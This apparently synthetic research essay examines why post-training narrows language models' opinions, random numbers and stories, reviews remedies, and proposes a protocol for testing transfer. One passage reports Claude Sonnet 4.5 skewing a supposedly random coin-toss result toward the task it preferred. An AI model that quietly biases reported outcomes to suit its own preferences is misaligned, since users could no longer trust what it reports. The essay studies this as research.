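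The models mostly failed at steering and recognition on the same questions. On a smaller set, they recognized the right answer but did not give it when told to. Dierking and colleagues conclude that the loss of steerability was mainly associated with a failure to recognize the other view, and that refusal accounted for only a small share of it.

However, a model can fail the recognition test and still have the knowledge. A model that guessed independently would pass 25 percent of questions, and one that always chose the trained side would pass none. The score of 11 percent therefore suggests that the models often chose the trained side whatever the prompt asked.

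The written answers support this interpretation. Late in training, the Llama models chose the trained side under both instructions on almost every multiple-choice question. But when told to argue for the opposite side in their own words, they leaned towards that side, scoring 4.89 on the scale where 4 means ignoring the instruction and 7 means following it fully. They had lost some of their ability to express the opposite view, but much less than the multiple-choice results suggest.

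The default changed faster than this ability declined. After 48 training steps, the default in written answers had made about three-quarters of its eventual move towards the trained side, while the score for arguing the opposite side had fallen from 6.28 to 5.94, less than a third of its eventual decline. A developer who stopped training early could therefore have a model that defaults to one side but still argues for other views fairly well on request.

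Recognition training is good evidence that developers can treat the two problems separately. It restored steerability while leaving most default answers on the trained side, although the result varied between runs. In the model trained towards short-term benefits, only 35 percent of default answers stayed on the trained side. The researchers also note that the steering and recognition prompts are worded alike, so some of the improvement may come from practice with similar prompts.

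### Political questions

A smaller experiment used 719 political questions from Pew surveys. The researchers chose questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans clearly disagreed, then trained models towards the majority position of one group or the other. The starting model already gave the liberal group's answer to 82 percent of the test questions. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' default answers matched the side they were trained towards on 93 percent of the questions, averaged over the two directions.

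Steerability fell from 46 to 31 percent, but recognition rose from 13 to 33 percent. If lost recognition were the main reason for lost steerability, both should have fallen, as they did on the everyday dilemmas. Recognition training still raised steerability to 66 percent and left the default at 90 percent. But the starting model had been poor at the recognition task, so the gain may have come more from new learning than from recovery.

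### The missing control

Dierking and colleagues tested only values and opinions. Their appendices report no tests of random numbers, one-word choices or stories on neutral subjects. In the one-sided experiments, they tested each model only on the dimension they had trained it on. We therefore don't know whether a model trained to favour the group would also start to prefer predictability, let alone whether its random numbers would narrow.

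This is a serious gap in the evidence for hypothesis (c). The experiments show that one-sided data can shift a model's opinions, but (c) also requires the other kinds of output to stay as varied as before. The training taught each model to give one definite answer to every prompt, which might also make its numbers and stories less varied.

Researchers could check this by training one copy of a model on answers that all take one side and another on the same questions with a coin toss deciding the side for each. Both copies would learn to give definite answers, but only the first would learn a consistent view. Comparing their random numbers, stories and opinions with the starting model's would then separate the two effects:

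- If numbers and stories narrowed equally in both copies, training on single answers would be enough to explain it.
- If they stayed varied in both copies while the first copy's answers moved to one side and became less varied, that would be strong evidence for (c).
- If they narrowed only in the first copy, learning a consistent view would itself have affected unrelated output.

### Developers' rules on contested topics

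Some narrowing of opinions is deliberate. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the 2025 version's rules, which include assuming an objective point of view and presenting perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum. Both were user-level rules, which a user can override. The wording may have changed since then, as OpenAI keeps revising the document and Dierking and colleagues cite a version dated 18 August 2026.

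Anthropic has a similar aim. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) says the company trains its assistant Claude to treat opposing political views with equal depth and quality of analysis. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions*, Anthropic uses both system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation, and training that rewards neutral answers. Any narrowing caused by a system prompt would disappear when researchers test the model without that prompt.

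Rules like these can reduce variety even when they work as intended. On Anthropic's test of even-handedness in late 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95 percent. A model that gave the same balanced answer every time could score 100 percent while being completely collapsed by the usual measures of variety across samples.

This cause fits written answers best. A rule about balance would lead a model to present both sides of a controversial question, as Llama 2 Chat tends to do. It would also explain the neutral answers on immigration that Bhatia and colleagues traced to replies written by GPT-3.5.

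A rule of neutrality fits multiple-choice answers less well. A model that followed one should not approve of Joe Biden almost every time, as text-davinci-003 did. A rule about contested topics also would not explain why answers to Sorensen and colleagues' personality questionnaire narrowed.

A rule can also ask for neutrality and still favour one side in practice. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* objects that choosing "important context" is inseparable from controversy. Two assistants could both aim for balance and include different facts. According to *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, OpenAI's bias tests check for one-sided coverage and for the model speaking as if it had political opinions, but the company does not define bias.

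Testing a model's steerability could help tell deliberate restraint from one-sided data. OpenAI wants models to follow a chain of command that includes instructions from developers and users, partly because it values intellectual freedom. If training on such rules worked as intended, the default would be narrow, but users could still get any reasonable view by asking. One-sided training eventually damaged steerability as well. A model that presents both sides by default but argues well for either on request would therefore fit the rules better than biased data, while biased data would better explain a model that always takes the same side, even when told not to.

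The documents also cover much more than politics. Guo and Wolfe (2026) explain in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* that the Model Spec sets defaults for personality and style, and that OpenAI keeps adjusting its systems to follow it more closely. Rules about style could make stories more alike while rules about politics make opinions more alike. A developer could then relax one set without affecting the other, even though both came from the same document.

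### One consistent character

A base model has learned to continue text by people with many different views, while an assistant usually speaks as one character. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that a base model can simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and other AI systems, and that post-training mainly chooses and refines one of them, the Assistant.

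They don't discuss the loss of variety across samples, but their account suggests a reason for it. If $C$ is the character and $Y$ is the answer, the total entropy divides into two parts:

$$H(Y)=I(C;Y)+H(Y\mid C).$$

The first part, the mutual information, is the variety that comes from differences between characters. The second is the variety within each character's answers, averaged across characters. When a model settles on one character, the first part disappears and only that character's own variety remains.

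Suppose a base model imitates many characters, each equally likely. Half always support a tax and half always oppose it, so the model's answers have 1 bit of entropy. Choosing one character reduces this to zero. But if every character picks evenly among ten numbers, all 3.32 bits of entropy come from variation within each character, so choosing one character loses none of it. Stories fall between these cases, because an author can write many plots but may return to favourite themes.

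If this simple version is right, opinions should narrow most and random numbers least. But post-training almost eliminated variety in gemma-3-4b's random numbers. The account can explain this only if the character has a favourite number. This is conceivable, because an assistant normally starts each conversation with no memory of the last one, so it could pick its favourite every time without noticing the repetition.

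A character could have a favourite word in the same way. Claude Fable 5's consistent choice of gouda as a cheese looks like a personal taste. A single character could therefore narrow several kinds of output, not only opinions, which fits hypothesis (a) or (b) better than (c).

Tastes that many models share are harder to explain, because different developers presumably train different characters. Marks and colleagues suggest that text about earlier chatbots influences the characters of newer ones. This might explain why so many assistants choose "serendipity" when asked for a word, but the researchers did not test it.

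The researchers did find a case in which a model's apparent preferences affected a supposedly random event. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a message from a user who was about to toss a coin. If the coin landed heads, the model would solve a problem about dice, and if it landed tails, the model would help poison a city's water supply. The model had to write the rest of the user's message, including the result. It wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent of the time. The researchers tried 50 versions with different tasks, switching which task went with heads. The post-trained model consistently favoured the result that led to its preferred task, while its base model usually gave each result a probability of about 50 percent.

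So post-training can make a coin toss less random when the result matters to the character. But ordinary random numbers don't matter to the character, so the experiment does not explain why they narrow. Claude may also have been avoiding harmful text in general. It changed the subject when given the start of a document about making anthrax, even though no assistant was speaking in the document.

Their account does explain why one-sided training spreads to new topics. It assumes that training a model on an answer makes it more like the sort of person who would give that answer. Someone who puts the group first at school will probably do so at work, so training a model on questions about school should also change its answers about work. By the same reasoning, the model should also write more stories about families and villages, but Dierking and colleagues did not test outputs of this kind.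 The account explains the failures of recognition less well, since a person with firm views can usually tell which answer an opponent would choose.

A character's own views and a developer's rules could also work together. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic hopes that Claude can have good values and also be good at its job, as a person can. A professional may hold political views without volunteering them to clients. A model trained to behave this way could present both sides in a written answer but consistently choose the same option when a survey forces it to pick one. This could explain why some models look balanced in free text and one-sided in multiple choice, but it is speculation.

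Marks and colleagues are unsure how fully their account describes assistants. According to RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* (2026), training a model's character was still largely unexplored in public research as of mid-2026.

Researchers could test this account without further training by describing one person in detail to a base model and asking it for opinions, numbers, words and stories in that person's voice. If fixing a character is enough to cause the narrowing, the base model should lose variety across these tasks in roughly the same proportions as its post-trained version. Fortier and colleagues ran a similar test by having base models complete metaphors after an assistant's opening. Repeating their test with survey questions would show whether an assistant's voice narrows opinions as strongly as it narrows metaphors.

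## Testing whether a remedy for one kind of output repairs the others

If a developer trains a narrowed model only to pick numbers evenly, and its stories and survey answers also become more varied, the three kinds of output probably share a mechanism. If only the numbers improve, the causes may differ, or a single cause may have produced separate habits. Example responses that lack variety could teach a model both to answer "oak" when asked for a tree and to name its heroes Elias, and training away one habit might not remove the other.

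This test can show a shared cause only if the remedy would not also repair outputs narrowed by separate causes. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2, for instance, turns a 90/10 split between two one-token answers into 75/25, whatever produced the split. Training can have the same weakness if it teaches a model a general rule, such as varying its answer whenever several would do.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

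Verbalized sampling changes only the prompt. The user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. Zhang and colleagues, who also proposed typicality bias as a cause of narrowing, argue that a narrowed model gives the most typical reply to any prompt. If the prompt asks for one joke, that reply is the most typical joke, but if it asks for several jokes with probabilities, the reply should be a distribution similar to the one the model learned in pretraining. Quality falls when the model has to write too many answers at once, so they request a few at a time and repeat the prompt.

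In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as ordinary prompts and recovered 66.8 percent of the base model's diversity. Human ratings rose by 25.7 percent, and the researchers report no loss of factual accuracy or safety. In simulated conversations where one speaker asks another for a donation, the amounts donated came closer to those people gave.

They also asked models to name a US state. With an ordinary prompt, the models repeatedly answered with states such as California and Texas. With verbalized sampling, Claude 4 Sonnet's stated probabilities, averaged over ten trials, closely followed how often each state appears in a public collection of pretraining text.

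So one remedy helps with stories, simulated behaviour and short factual choices, but this is weak evidence for a common cause. A model writing a list has its earlier items in context and can avoid repeating them, regardless of why its separate replies are alike. West and Potts observed this when their post-trained models gave ten numbers in one reply. The results are better evidence that much of the lost variety is still available in the model.

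Testing opinions would need extra care. When a model gives a probability for each answer to a poll question, the probabilities may describe public opinion, and the model could still give the same answer every time when asked directly.

### Training on random choices

Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models*, came closest to a real transfer test. (This is a different research group from the one behind verbalized sampling.) They fine-tuned post-trained models to match a chosen distribution. If $p^*(y\mid x)$ is the desired probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, training minimizes

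$$-\sum_y p^*(y\mid x)\,\ln \pi(y\mid x).$$

This is smallest when the model's distribution $\pi$ equals $p^*$. Ordinary fine-tuning on a single example response is the special case in which $p^*$ gives that response a probability of 1. The training took at most 50 steps and changed less than 0.1 percent of the parameters.

The first two tasks were picking a number from 1 to 10 and picking a first name. For names, the researchers drew 200 examples from US birth records. The table shows their entropies converted to effective numbers of answers.

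| Model | Numbers, before | Numbers, after | Names, before | Names, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 3.2 | 9.8 | 24 | 296 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 2.9 | 9.9 | 26 | 340 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.6 | 10.0 | 56 | 324 |

A sample of real names had an effective number of about 620. Most names the tuned models produced were not among their 200 examples, so the models had not simply memorized them. The untuned models would have needed a temperature above 10 to reach the same entropy.

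The researchers then trained each model on five of six groups of tasks (first names, African countries, fruit, dates, numbers and occupations) and tested it on the sixth. Entropy rose substantially on the untrained group for all three models, although countries and fruit improved much more when the training included them. One Llama model not trained on occupations suggested "aromatherapist" when asked for a job beginning with A.

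The improvement also carried over to invented biographies, though Llama 2 had been trained only on the six groups, which did not include them. In 1,000 biographies written after training, the name Evelyn appeared 11 times, down from 284 before, and the birth year 1985 appeared 211 times, down from 764. Descriptions of the person's achievements also used more varied words. Scores on a general test of writing and reasoning hardly changed.

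This is good evidence that different short choices share something that training can change, but it is narrower than it first appears. A biography consists largely of names, dates, places and jobs, which resemble the training tasks. The measure of variety for the achievements counted distinct words, and that count can rise without any change in meaning. Most of the prompts also asked for something "random", so the models may have learned only how to respond to that word, which few people use when they ask for a story or an opinion.

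The experiments did not include opinion surveys, but Zhang and colleagues suggest that each option on a rating scale should be equally likely in advance. That would be the wrong target for a poll. If 90 percent of people support a policy and a model trained on random numbers moves from 99 percent support to 50 percent, its entropy rises but it matches the public less closely.

### Giving variety its own weight

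Soft Preference Learning, the remedy that Slocum and colleagues propose, gives the entropy part of the KL penalty its own weight, written $w$ here. The ideal result becomes

$$\pi^*(y)\propto \pi_0(y)^{\beta/w}\,e^{r(y)/w}.$$

Setting $w$ equal to β gives ordinary preference optimization. When raters split 55 to 45 between two stances that start out equally common, raising $w$ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the majority stance's share from 88 to 73 percent, and raising it to 1 lowers the share to 55 percent, matching the raters.

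The new formula is the old optimum raised to the power $\beta/w$, so $w/\beta$ acts as a temperature on whole responses. This keeps the responses in the same order of probability, so a coherent story should stay more likely than a broken one. An ordinary temperature flattens each token's distribution separately, which gives a long response hundreds of chances for an error.

The researchers trained a post-trained Mistral model on chat preferences with ordinary DPO and with their modified version. When asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative, the ordinary DPO model kept using the same doctor's name, gender and family relationship. Raising its temperature to 1.4 added variety but also produced non-words. The modified version, with $w/\beta$ at 2, added variety with much less damage. On ordinary chat prompts, the modified version gave a better trade-off between diversity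 and quality than raising the temperature did, for all nine combinations of three diversity measures and three quality measures.

They also collected 32 written responses to each of the 60 statements in the Political Compass test, and a language model rated each response from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The new objective and a temperature of 1.4 both increased the spread of stances, by similar amounts on the median question, but the new objective's answers were more coherent. Some of the spread at the higher temperature may not reflect opinion. One published response from that setting breaks down into fragments of code and foreign text, and the rating model still scored it as strong agreement.

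This remedy therefore widened both stories and opinions after training on one set of preferences. But its effect is close to that of raising the temperature, which also widened both. Raising $w$ only for story prompts and then measuring political stances would have been a better test of a shared mechanism.

More variety can also lower accuracy when a question has one right answer. In a separate test, setting $w/\beta$ to 1.1 lowered accuracy on easy grade-school mathematics problems from 34 to 24 percent when the model had one attempt. But on the hardest problems, the share solved at least once in 128 attempts rose from 49 to 58 percent.

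### Preferring rare answers that are still good

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, kept the DPO objective and changed the pairs of responses that the model learns from. For each prompt, their method works as follows:

1. Sample many responses from the model and score each with a reward model.
2. Collect the responses whose scores are near the top, and choose the most unusual one as the preferred response.
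3. Collect those whose scores are near the bottom, and choose the most ordinary one as the rejected response.
4. Train on the pair with DPO.

A response can count as "unusual" if the model gives it a low probability, if its words are rare among the other responses, or if another language model rates it as different. The method works against any bias towards familiar text because the training data favour the less familiar of two good answers.

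In one test, Llama 3.1 8B had to generate a random person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. The original model named more than 10 percent of its people Astrid. The new method increased the variety of these details by up to 30.07 percent over the original model and 45.6 percent over online DPO, which keeps generating new training responses from the current model. It also produced higher-quality output than online DPO. Raising the temperature instead sharply reduced quality.

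The comparison with DPO also helps identify causes, because every correctly formatted description of a person earned the same reward, so neither raters' politics nor their taste in names could affect the training. DPO still made the answers less varied, especially in its online form. The larger loss online is consistent with the feedback process that can narrow equally rewarded answers. Lanchantin and colleagues note that as a model's answers become less varied, so does the training data it generates for itself.

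In a second test, models suggested five keywords for a story with a given title. The paper reports that story diversity increased by 74.6 percent, while the responses did about as well as before in comparisons with other models' responses. The researchers trained separately for each task, so these gains do not show whether learning to invent varied people also makes stories more varied.

### Training on many distributions together

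In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) took the opposite approach and trained on many kinds of variation together. Their training data covers more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including individual people's opinions, draws from numerical distributions and poems in a given form. Each training example describes a task and then lists several outputs from the same source in random order. The model learns to predict only the outputs. It has just the description when it predicts the first output, so it does best by spreading its probability over everything that fits. Predicting the later outputs teaches it to adjust to the ones it has already seen.

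The researchers applied this to three base models as an alternative to ordinary post-training, then tested them on sources they had not trained on. The table compares answers to GlobalOpinionQA and to a random-draw task called Urn. It gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the target distribution, where 0 is a perfect match. (These figures are not on the same scale as the Jensen–Shannon distances from the earlier survey comparison.)

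| Model and test | Base | Ordinary post-training | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, surveys | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| Gemma 3 12B, random draws | 0.071 | 0.185 | 0.021 |
| Qwen3 14B, surveys | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| Qwen3 14B, random draws | 0.059 | 0.198 | 0.051 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, surveys | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, random draws | 0.124 | 0.086 | 0.032 |

Spectrum Tuning matched both kinds of target much better than ordinary post-training did. It also works on models that have already narrowed. The average divergence over all the tests was 0.069 whether the researchers started from base models or post-trained ones, compared with 0.228 for post-trained models without Spectrum Tuning.

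Llama's results are slight evidence against a single common cause. Ordinary post-training made its survey answers match people's less well but its random draws more accurate, although according to the paper's text, post-training increased the divergence on every task. The base model may have made too little use of the description of the draw, in which case post-training could have improved this while still narrowing other choices.

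The tuned models also produced more usable variety on 22 tasks with many valid answers that software could check. Given only a task description, the tuned Gemma averaged 40.5 different valid answers in 100 tries, while the base model and the ordinary post-trained model each averaged at most 6.2. Human judges' ratings showed a similar advantage on one set of open-ended chat prompts. On another set, the tuned model did only about as well as a base model with a few examples in its prompt, partly because it often failed to follow requirements such as "in five words". Its general abilities were closer to a base model's than to an assistant's.

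To check whether further training of any kind would have helped, Sorensen and colleagues trained on the same amount of data from tasks with right answers. The average divergence was 0.111, compared with 0.086 for an equally small sample of the varied tasks, so the varied data itself helped. But the full collection mixes opinions, numbers and creative text, so the gains on surveys could come from the opinion data and the gains on random draws from the numerical data. Repeating the survey test after training without any opinion data would test whether the other data improves survey results.

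### Setting the spread of opinions alone

Dierking and colleagues designed a remedy that acts only on stance. The developer specifies how often each stance should appear, and training adds a penalty for departing from that target. Suppose ordinary preference optimization would give stance $s$ a share $p_R(s)$, the target share is $q(s)$, and the new penalty has weight $\lambda$. In the notation used here, the ideal share is

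$$p^*(s)\propto p_R(s)^{\beta/(\beta+\lambda)}\,q(s)^{\lambda/(\beta+\lambda)} .$$

If ordinary training with β at 0.05 would give one side 98 percent and the target is an even split, a λ of 0.05 lowers that share to 88 percent, and a λ of 0.45 lowers it to 60 percent. The method does not change the relative probabilities of responses that take the same stance. In theory, it can therefore restore a range of stances while leaving the arguments for each as repetitive as before.

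The practical version, called stance-distribution matching, uses a language model to rate the stance of each sampled response from 1 to 7. The researchers ran two preliminary experiments on a fine-tuned Llama 3 model. In each experiment, they set a target for one cultural value and rewarded one side of another.

In the first case, the target applied to views on hierarchy, and divergence from the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24. On the other value, competitive success versus care, the average probability of the rewarded side rose from 43 to 97 percent. In the second case, the target applied to individual autonomy versus group loyalty, and divergence fell from 1.12 to 0.67. On the other value, enjoyment versus restraint, the average probability of the rewarded side rose from 82 to 91 percent.

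The remedy widened one set of opinions while another narrowed in the same model, so the two can move separately. But this is not a fair test of whether the remedy transfers, because the reward pushed the second set to one side. A neutral test would be to leave the second value unrewarded and measure whether its answers widened too.

The method also pools responses from all prompts about the same value, because estimating the spread for each prompt would take too many samples. A model could therefore meet an even target by always favouring the group on half the questions and the individual on the other half, even though its stance would never change when a question was repeated. Random numbers and stories narrow across repeated answers to one prompt, so comparing them with this remedy would require measuring stance across repeated answers too.

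### Results by kind of output

The table shows what each remedy improved. A blank cell means the experiments described above gave no result for that kind of output.

| Remedy | Trained on | Surveys and opinions | Numbers and short choices | Stories | Brainstorming and open-ended requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized sampling | No training | Simulated donations closer to people's | US states closer to their frequency in pretraining text | More varied | Wider range of answers to open-ended questions |
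| Diffuse-distribution fine-tuning | Random choices | | More varied, including on choices left out of training | | |
| Soft Preference Learning | Chat preferences | Wider spread of political stances | | More varied characters | |
| Diverse Preference Optimization, first test | Invented people | | More varied names, cities and jobs | | |
| Diverse Preference Optimization, second test | Keywords for stories | | | More varied | |
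| Spectrum Tuning | A mixture of opinions, numbers and texts | Closer to people's answers | Closer to the correct proportions | | More distinct valid answers |
| Stance-distribution matching | Stances on one value | Closer to the target on that value | | | |

The rows with the most results are for remedies that act on all kinds of output or were trained on a mixture of them. Remedies with narrow training have results in only one column. None of these experiments trains a model on one kind of output and then tests it on the other three. That includes the experiments on annotation-anchored training, which protects the choice of content in stories, and recognition training, which helps a model take a requested viewpoint.

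### A protocol for testing transfer

Such an experiment would be fairly cheap, judging by how little training the random-choice study needed. It could proceed as follows:

1. Take post-trained models from several families, and measure the effective number of acceptable answers that each gives to survey questions, number requests, story prompts and brainstorming prompts.
2. Make four copies of each model and train each copy on varied, good answers to one of the four kinds, using the same method and the same number of examples. Avoid the word "random" in the prompts.
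3. Train four comparison copies on the same prompts with the model's usual answers, to show what further training does by itself.
4. Test every copy on all four kinds, and on factual questions that have one right answer.
5. Check the quality of the stories and ideas, and leave out any that are invalid before measuring variety.

The factual questions test whether training has made a copy more random in general. If a copy trained on numbers also starts naming different capitals of France, it has become more random overall. To allow for this, researchers can raise the untrained model's temperature until its factual answers vary as much as the copy's, then measure how much more its other outputs vary at that setting.

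Let $G$ be the gain in bits on one kind of output after training on another, $D$ the gain from training on that kind directly, and $C$ the gain from the matched temperature. The share of the repair that transfers is

$$T=\frac{G-C}{D-C}.$$

The ratio is 1 if training on the other kind of output works as well as direct training, and 0 if it works no better than the matched temperature. Suppose a model's stories start with an effective number of 4 plots. Training on numbers raises this to 6, training on stories raises it to 8, and the matched temperature raises it to 5. The gains are 0.58, 1 and 0.32 bits. Subtracting the temperature's gain from the other two shows that about 39 percent of the repair transfers. When direct training barely beats the temperature, the ratio is unstable, and the separate gains are more useful.

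Surveys should also include questions on which people largely agree. If training on random numbers pushes the model's answers to these questions towards an even split, it has taught the model to spread its answers without restoring a realistic range of opinion. Researchers should therefore report how far the model's answers are from human answers, along with the gain in entropy.

If a remedy for any one of the four kinds of output substantially repaired the others, that would favour hypothesis (a). Partial repair that was stronger between some kinds, such as brainstorming and stories, would favour (b). If remedies carried over among numbers, stories and brainstorming but had little effect to or from surveys, that would favour (c).

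Running the protocol with two different kinds of remedy would help. Training a model to match a target distribution supplies the missing variety directly, while training it to prefer unusual good answers reverses a possible cause of the narrowing. If both remedies produce the same pattern of transfer, that pattern is less likely to depend on the remedy. If a remedy doesn't transfer, the test would still need repeating with more examples and more varied prompts, because a model trained briefly on one format may not apply what it learned to another.
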